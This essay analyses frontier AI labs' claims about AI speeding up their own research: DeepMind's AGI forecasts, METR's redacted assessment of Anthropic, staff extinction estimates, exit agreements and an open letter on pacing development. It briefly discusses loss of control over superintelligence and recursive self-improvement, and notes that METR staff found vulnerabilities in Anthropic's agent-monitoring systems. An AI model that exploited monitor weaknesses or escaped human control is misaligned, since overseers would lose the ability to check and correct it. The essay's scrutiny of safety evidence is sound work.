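A simpler step would be to ask Kavukcuoglu how much longer the recent gains would have taken without AI. The answer would be a guess, but it would be more precise than "a major factor", which could mean "a tenth longer" or "twice as long". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which seemed to claim that an AI model had made its staff four times as productive without making clear what that meant or how carefully it had surveyed them. Redwood Research still considers a good survey of employees, managers and leaders one of the best ways to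 measure the effect, especially for models that the public can't use. Google DeepMind could run one and publish the questions along with the answers.

If Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps with many steps, a one-sentence definition would clear up that part of the question. If the company repeats his claim in its next safety report, with data, there will be much less reason to suspect that it tells regulators one thing and investors another.

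### A plan with a date in it

Google DeepMind has often published long technical documents that do little to commit it to a forecast. In April 2025, for example, its researchers published a 145-page paper setting out their two lines of defence against misaligned AI. They sorted the dangers into four kinds: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by an AI, and structural harms that arise when many people and systems interact and nobody is clearly at fault. The paper deals mainly with misuse and misalignment, which developers can address by technical means. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz praised the company for writing its plan down at all, which he considered much better than keeping it private.

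The researchers used the "plausible" arrival of powerful AI by 2030 as a planning assumption. If such systems might come that soon, safety researchers need methods they can quickly apply to AI built with roughly today's techniques. Planning for an event can be sensible even if it is unlikely, just as people insure their houses without forecasting a fire. But some readers took the assumption for a forecast. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, used the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030". He also praised the company's honesty about the challenge of misalignment, and was puzzled that such worrying statements from the whole industry drew so little attention.

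The company was less open about its product at the time. A week after the paper came out, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a document describing a model's capabilities, limitations and tests), apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. The Argon report, which Google published in the same month as the model, is a clear improvement.

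### Hassabis, Amodei and 2030

The most definite forecasts have come from Demis Hassabis. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Science Acceleration*, he put the chance of transformative AGI by 2030 at 50%. This is a much better forecast than "plausible" because it has a date and a probability, although "transformative" still needs a definition. Hassabis has been fairly consistent on this, more so than Amodei on powerful AI. He later told Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, which again points to 2030.

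Hassabis and Amodei disagreed at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 over how soon AI would bring scientific breakthroughs. That month Amodei also wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. The two men's dates don't strictly conflict, because someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 might give it a 15% chance by January 2028, which is enough to say it "could" arrive by then. But Amodei's powerful AI outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, while Google DeepMind's AGI need only match humans at most cognitive tasks. Amodei therefore suggests an earlier date for a more capable system, so the two men disagree more than their dates alone would suggest. Measuring the gap would require both men's probabilities for the same system by the same date.

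Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind as senior vice president, while Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In his November interview, Kavukcuoglu called AGI the lab's long-term goal and said that its exact definition remained unsettled. The published accounts of the interview do not suggest that he adopted Hassabis's date for AGI.

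### Whether an interview speaks for the company

A chief executive who talks to a newspaper about the company's work speaks for the company in a way that Jack Clark does not in his personal newsletter. Kavukcuoglu's remark should therefore count as a statement by Google DeepMind, and outsiders are entitled to ask how it fits with the October report. The remark is a claim about what caused past gains, not a forecast, so Google should already have the evidence for it.

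Hassabis's 50% estimate is harder to attribute. He led the company when he gave it, and presumably acted on it in deciding what to build and how quickly. But Google DeepMind has never included the number in a document of its own, and a new head can drop it without announcing a change. The forecast can reasonably be scored as Hassabis's own and treated as strong evidence of what the company's leadership believed at the time. Google DeepMind's official position is still that AGI could arrive "within the coming years".

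Another weakness of interviews as records is that most people learn what an executive said from a journalist's summary, which can omit an important qualification. The coverage included Kavukcuoglu's view that humans must stay involved, but a reader who saw only a headline about AI building itself would have believed nearly the opposite of what Google had reported in October.

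## METR's assessment of Anthropic and what was redacted

Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind did their own measurements. In the assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase was due to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment.

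### METR and its access

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free tokens and access to models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

METR had criticised Anthropic before. In a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too poorly framed to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research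 substantially before automating it fully. METR examined that possibility in its November assessment.

This time METR had much better access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". METR's evaluators did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the assessment that also lists Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance among the material reviewed.

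Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore still don't know whether safety research is getting a fair share of a much faster programme.

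### Twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It also knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

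Bot Mutiny gives the results, which vary a good deal with the method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

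The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the index alone can't rule out that Anthropic barely sped up.

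METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. The range of 1.3 to 3 is a statement about what would surprise METR's staff, with no probability attached, so it is looser than a confidence interval, which is what Mowshowitz calls it. Most of the team, but not all, held the view that the figure was "about twice".

The index has other weaknesses. Anthropic's models now score so well on many of the index's benchmarks that they have little room to improve. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches. Each evaluation therefore has more influence on the score.

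Anyone can make a rough check with public models. Greenblatt's doubling times for METR's time horizon, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, average about 5.1 months over METR's baseline period. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, and

5.1 / 3.6 ≈ 1.4

This exactly matches METR's figure for all developers, partly by luck, since the newer measurements use harder tasks. Still, the match suggests that the public evidence supports a clear acceleration but not a doubling. The case for a doubling depends on Anthropic's unreleased models and on evidence that readers can't see.

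METR's figure was lower when it included other developers, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far they apply to other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this limitation when it reported that Anthropic was developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

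### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more.

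The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI therefore made progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would have been. The AI Futures Project uses the same figure. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

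Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that the 12 and the 2 fit together. In her model, AI improves through more computing power for training and through better methods. Suppose computing power contributes c to the normal pace and methods contribute m, and AI makes only the methods improve faster, by a factor of k. Progress overall then speeds up by a factor of

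(c + k × m) / (c + m)

For overall progress to double, k has to be 3 if the two contributions are equal, or 2.5 if methods contribute twice as much. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Progress in methods depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, making the labour L times faster speeds up this progress by a factor of only √L. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

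That is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement is not strong evidence for either figure. The staff's emoji poll might as easily have produced 5 or 20, and Cotra's figure depends on her assumption about experiments.

### The redaction terms

Before the November assessment, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under stricter terms. Anthropic could veto publication and remove any part of the text, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report.

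The new terms worked as follows:

1. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions.
2. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, without METR's agreement.
3. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR cites its October 2026 statement of its approach to risk assessment for this right.
4. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

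METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

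Without the third term, readers would have seen an argument based on the AECI and probably judged METR's confidence by that argument alone. They now know that METR had other, stronger reasons. They also know that the missing evidence is not conclusive, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

Better access seems to have led to more redaction. In a pilot exercise earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes an assurance that none of the four had withheld information important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. In November, however, METR was using internal training data that would be commercially valuable to a rival. A company is unlikely to let an evaluator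 see such data and also publish all of it.

### A worked example: bottlenecks

Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, could stop research at Anthropic from continuing to speed up. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In its table, METR lists the details of bottlenecks among the things it saw but couldn't describe, along with key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

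The table below uses Cotra's formula to show how much those details matter. It gives computing power and methods equal weight, and leaves out the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. One column follows Cotra in assuming that labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods. The other assumes that experiments matter three times as much as labour, so methods speed up by only the fourth root of L.

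| Researchers work | Progress if labour and experiments matter equally | Progress if experiments matter three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | 5.5 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast |

Both columns are currently compatible with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so readers can't tell from the published figures which is closer to the truth. But with much better AI, Anthropic would make more than five years of progress in a year under the left-hand column, and about two under the right-hand column.

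Readers can check the arithmetic and the scores of Anthropic's public models, and can watch whether those models keep improving at the faster pace. But they have to trust METR on which bottlenecks it looked for, how it measured them and how close Anthropic was to hitting one. "No observed bottlenecks" might mean that METR had strong evidence against them or that none had yet appeared in a few months of data.

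METR publicly reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR published no forecast for future models.

### Why Google DeepMind found no speed-up

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own research. Part of the explanation may be that the companies differ. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but revenue also pays for researchers and experiments. Anthropic may also have made better use of its own AI.

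The dates of the baselines explain less than one might expect. METR's baseline begins a month before the industry-wide jump in pace that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, and Google's trend line begins several months after it, so both comparisons are mostly with the faster period. A bigger problem is that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

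The indices differ more. Google's index covers 92 benchmarks, whereas Anthropic has used as few as 11 evaluations. Google's index also includes 123 models, presumably many from other companies, and METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers.

Google's score is consistent with a modest acceleration, because a year of progress at a pace about a third faster would also explain Gemini 4 Argon's lead over the trend. Both companies' figures could therefore fit a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4 times. Much of the disagreement would then be about the cause of the speed-up, which Google took to be computing power and organisational investment.

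METR was better placed than Google to judge the cause, because it had seen Anthropic's data on computing power and had no models of its own to promote. Google had all its own data but gave outsiders no way to check its explanation. The obvious next step would be for Google to give METR access on the same terms as Anthropic did, so that one team could apply one method to both companies.

### What a trusted outsider is worth

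Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and as much of their reasoning as they can. (Amodei has since proposed that the law should require evaluators inside AI companies.)

METR's work on the August risk report is the best argument for this arrangement. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in Benzinga's (2026) summary, not twice as fast as it would be without AI. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from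 one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been true, since METR's central figures imply that even in October AI alone had made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. But few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed that the company's estimate was so close to 2, and nobody without the private report could have pointed this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

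Payment is a minor concern here because METR took no money from Anthropic, only free tokens that it used mostly for data analysis. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

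METR's dependence on access is harder to avoid, because it can do this kind of work only where a company gives it access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It was fairly gentle about the result of the redactions, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Still, METR's record is reassuring. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in May, and in March it reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

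Anthropic had little reason to dispute the acceleration finding, so it was not a hard test of METR's independence. Amodei had been warning about faster AI research since September, and investors may well like the idea. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

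Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. He wanted fewer redactions, but preferred a redacted report to none. The findings didn't surprise him, and he was struck that they had surprised METR's team. Their surprise makes the findings more credible, since evaluators who expected little acceleration are unlikely to have imagined it in ambiguous data. Mowshowitz also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said Congress should ask for the full report.

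Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Yet six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she had warned against relying on evaluators' private judgement, arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to simply verify what companies claim. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an evaluator could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A financial auditor can certify accounts without publishing every invoice because the auditor applies rules that other auditors know. METR had to decide for itself what the evidence meant, and other researchers can't check its reasoning for mistakes because they haven't seen it.

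More evaluators would help with this. Anthropic is already working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and a second team could read the redacted evidence and report whether it would have reached METR's figure of 80%. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted material after a set period. Details of how it trained models in 2026 will be of little use to a rival by 2028, and METR would know that others would eventually check its judgement.

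## Extinction estimates from employees and executives

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over where faster AI research was leading, two months before METR published its assessment of the company. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of 2030. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

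*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His accusation was therefore mostly a prediction about how Anthropic would behave, and it gave outsiders no specific wrongdoing to investigate.

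Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was unclear whether the company was heading towards one. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

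Hubinger also wrote that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said was "happening faster than we thought", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Most headlines left this out.

### How the companies replied

Neither company immediately answered reporters, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had always been transparent about the "unprecedented risks" of AI, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. The quoted reply doesn't accept or dispute Hubinger's 10% estimate, or address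 his remark that there is no plan.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that, the week before Coxon resigned, Altman blamed some of the public's unease on the industry's "terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits.

Anthropic's official position was still the one in its August risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, though the company was "less confident" of this than before. A BBC article reprinted in Nairobi Law Monthly presents this rating alongside Hubinger's estimate. The two are compatible, because the report covers the models Anthropic has now and his estimate covers the next ten years. But someone who read only the report would not have learned that the company's head of alignment science thinks extinction by 2036 is a serious possibility.

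### What the leaders have said

In 2023, Dario Amodei said on The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10 to 25%. His estimate included misuse of AI and conflict over it, as well as failures of the AI itself. In 2025 he told Axios that the chance of things going "really, really badly" was 25%. In January 2026 he wrote that we are "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). He may mean that the danger has become more likely or only that it will come sooner.

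Elon Musk said at a conference in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20%. Accounts differ on which event Hinton's own 10–20% refers to. Axios describes it as the chance that AI causes human extinction, and Lichtenberg as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe.

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have been less exact. In January 2023 Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", without saying how likely it was. In July 2026 he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hassabis said on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 that he gives no number because it would imply precision that nobody has, though he called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Both men, along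 with Amodei, signed the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the statement did not call for restrictions.

Meta's senior scientists have disagreed about the dangers of AI. The same overview lists Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist until 2025, as a sceptic of existential risk. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, signed a July 2026 letter warning that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to control it.

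| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not stated |
| Musk, 2024 | About 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It would be natural to read the table as showing that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. But "AI could kill all humans" is one outcome, and "really, really badly" covers many, perhaps including a permanent dictatorship or a war that most people survive. To get Amodei's chance of extinction one would need to know how many of his bad outcomes end that way:

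P(extinction) = P(very bad outcome) × P(extinction, given a very bad outcome)

Amodei has not published an estimate of what share of the outcomes covered by his 25% figure would involve extinction. If 40% would, his figure implies a 10% chance of extinction, about the same as Hubinger's estimate. If only 10% would, it implies 2.5%.

Even colleagues answering the same post used different definitions. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Samuel Marks as saying that AI could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". This definition is broader than Hubinger's, so its probability would have to be at least as high.

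The periods differ too. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which presumably means 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the part that falls before the end of 2030 is

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger called Coxon correct but did not put a 10% chance on extinction by Coxon's deadline. The chance by then would be below 10% if most of the danger comes later, when AI is more capable.

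Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, wrote that if companies build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". In that case, he added, most people could die. This is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate, because the overall risk also depends on how likely companies are to build such a system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Christiano gave a 30% chance to companies building it, a 60% chance to losing control of it if they did, and a 50% chance to most people then dying. The overall chance of most people, not everyone, dying would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%.

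The wording of a question can change the estimates people give. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan reports that the typical answer was 5%, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second figure should have been lower. AI Impacts put the questions to different random groups, so chance may explain part of the gap. A vivid story about how a disaster happens may also make the disaster seem more likely. If one person estimates 5% and another 10%, their beliefs may therefore not differ.

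### What an outsider can learn from one person's estimate

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) calls a personal probability for an unprecedented event a considered guess, "not a measurement", and says some serious researchers put the chance of extinction near zero. No company has published a calculation behind such a figure. Hubinger gave only a total, without separate chances for superintelligence arriving by 2036, for alignment failing and for the failure killing everyone, so critics can accept or reject his total but can't dispute each step.

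In the labs, according to Axios, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That makes it less reassuring than it sounds, because ignorance about whether a technology will kill everyone is a good reason for caution. Someone who had thought the chance was 1%, and now gives Hubinger's 10% a weight of one fifth, would move to

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

So even a reader who mostly distrusts Hubinger has reason to nearly triple their estimate. How much weight he deserves is debatable. He knows Anthropic's research better than almost any outsider, but people who expect catastrophe are more likely to take jobs trying to prevent it, and Anthropic recruits people with that concern. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, but no published survey of Anthropic's staff can be used to check this.

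Hubinger's remark about the plan is better evidence than his percentage. He leads much of the relevant work, so he should know whether a plan exists, and Anthropic could refute him by producing one. The remark is also consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding that no company had published a plan with limits on the risk of losing control.

Coxon also told *The Wall Street Journal* that on the more aggressive timelines, which he found plausible, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. State of AI recommends writing this claim down and checking it later, but forecasts of what "could" happen are almost impossible to refute.

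The size of the audience is little evidence that the warning is right. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with about 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million for a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. He suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public, and that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The attention had political effects. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

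### Whether naming a number costs anything

One reason to think these statements are candid is that the speakers or their employers stood to lose by them. Coxon gave up unvested shares. Hubinger announced that his employer had no plan weeks before it expected to publish a share prospectus, in which it would be legally liable for how it described its risks. State of AI argues that no bank preparing such a sale would want that headline, and that companies normally pay to suppress such messages. That seems right, and it makes a marketing stunt unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate, since people can make large sacrifices for beliefs that are sincere but false.

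Critics reply that a warning means little if the company doesn't act on it. Newport, a computer scientist, complains that Anthropic's staff describe a weapon of mass destruction and then declare that they have no interest in stopping. Neither post he quotes includes that declaration, and Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. But Newport is right that the estimate did not change what Anthropic builds. Fortune (2026) also criticizes posts like Coxon's for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do.

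Neither Hubinger nor the spokesperson named a percentage at which Anthropic would stop. The slowdown policy the spokesperson cited leaves this unclear, since the company now promises to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. A commitment that could put Anthropic at a disadvantage might read: "We will not train a more capable model while our safety staff's median estimate of extinction within ten years is above 2%."

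A serious drawback of such a rule is that everyone involved would have a reason to lower their estimates if a high one could halt a project worth billions. Staff who refused might be left off the panel. Hubinger could be frank partly because his answer had no consequences. It may be best to keep personal estimates that way and attach consequences to things that are harder to distort, such as whether a written alignment plan exists and has passed outside review.

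### When OpenAI's leavers could not speak

In 2024 a person leaving OpenAI risked far more by criticising it than Coxon did. That May the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), described an exit agreement that banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

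Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records that he admitted the provision had been in the exit documents, wrote that he had not known about it but should have, and called himself "genuinely embarrassed". On 23 May the company confirmed that it was releasing former staff from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release covered "a majority" of them. Outsiders had no good way to find out who was still bound by the original terms, because those people could not mention the terms.

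In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to promise to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their accusation that companies stifle criticism and oversight. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including every signer who still worked at OpenAI.

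By September 2026, Coxon could accuse OpenAI of gambling with people's lives while still holding its shares, and Hubinger and Marks could agree with him under their own names while employed at Anthropic. Some states have also passed laws protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. But employees still face financial pressure. Coxon says Anthropic's shares vest only after six months, so a new employee who wants to leave in protest has to weigh that against losing the shares.

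### More than a thousand signatures and no number

Coxon and Hubinger had both signed a much milder statement six weeks earlier. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

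A copy of the list from that day, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. He also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, but neither endorsed Hubinger's estimate.

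The letter never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, accused the signers of understating the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers would close a bridge if they had a similar dispute about its safety. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because blunter language would have lost signatures.

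The vagueness also makes it hard to tell from a signature what the signer fears. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes wide disagreement in the comments some signers left. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed out of a preference for a planned approach over a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers and found that they didn't want a pause.

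Outsiders therefore have one precise estimate from one employee and a vague warning from more than a thousand. An anonymous staff survey could provide precise estimates from many employees if every company asked the same question: "What is the chance that AI kills at least 99% of people before 1 January 2037, if governments add no new restrictions?" The companies would publish the full spread of answers by seniority, which would also show whether Marks is right that the most senior people are the most afraid.

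## How companies justify building what they warn about

In early 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a strategy statement explaining why a company that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would build it anyway. Both have kept their main arguments since then, but they have changed their promises about how to address the danger several times.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, that this could begin within a decade, and that it wasn't confident things would go well. It admitted that almost everyone who has claimed such impact for their own work has been wrong.

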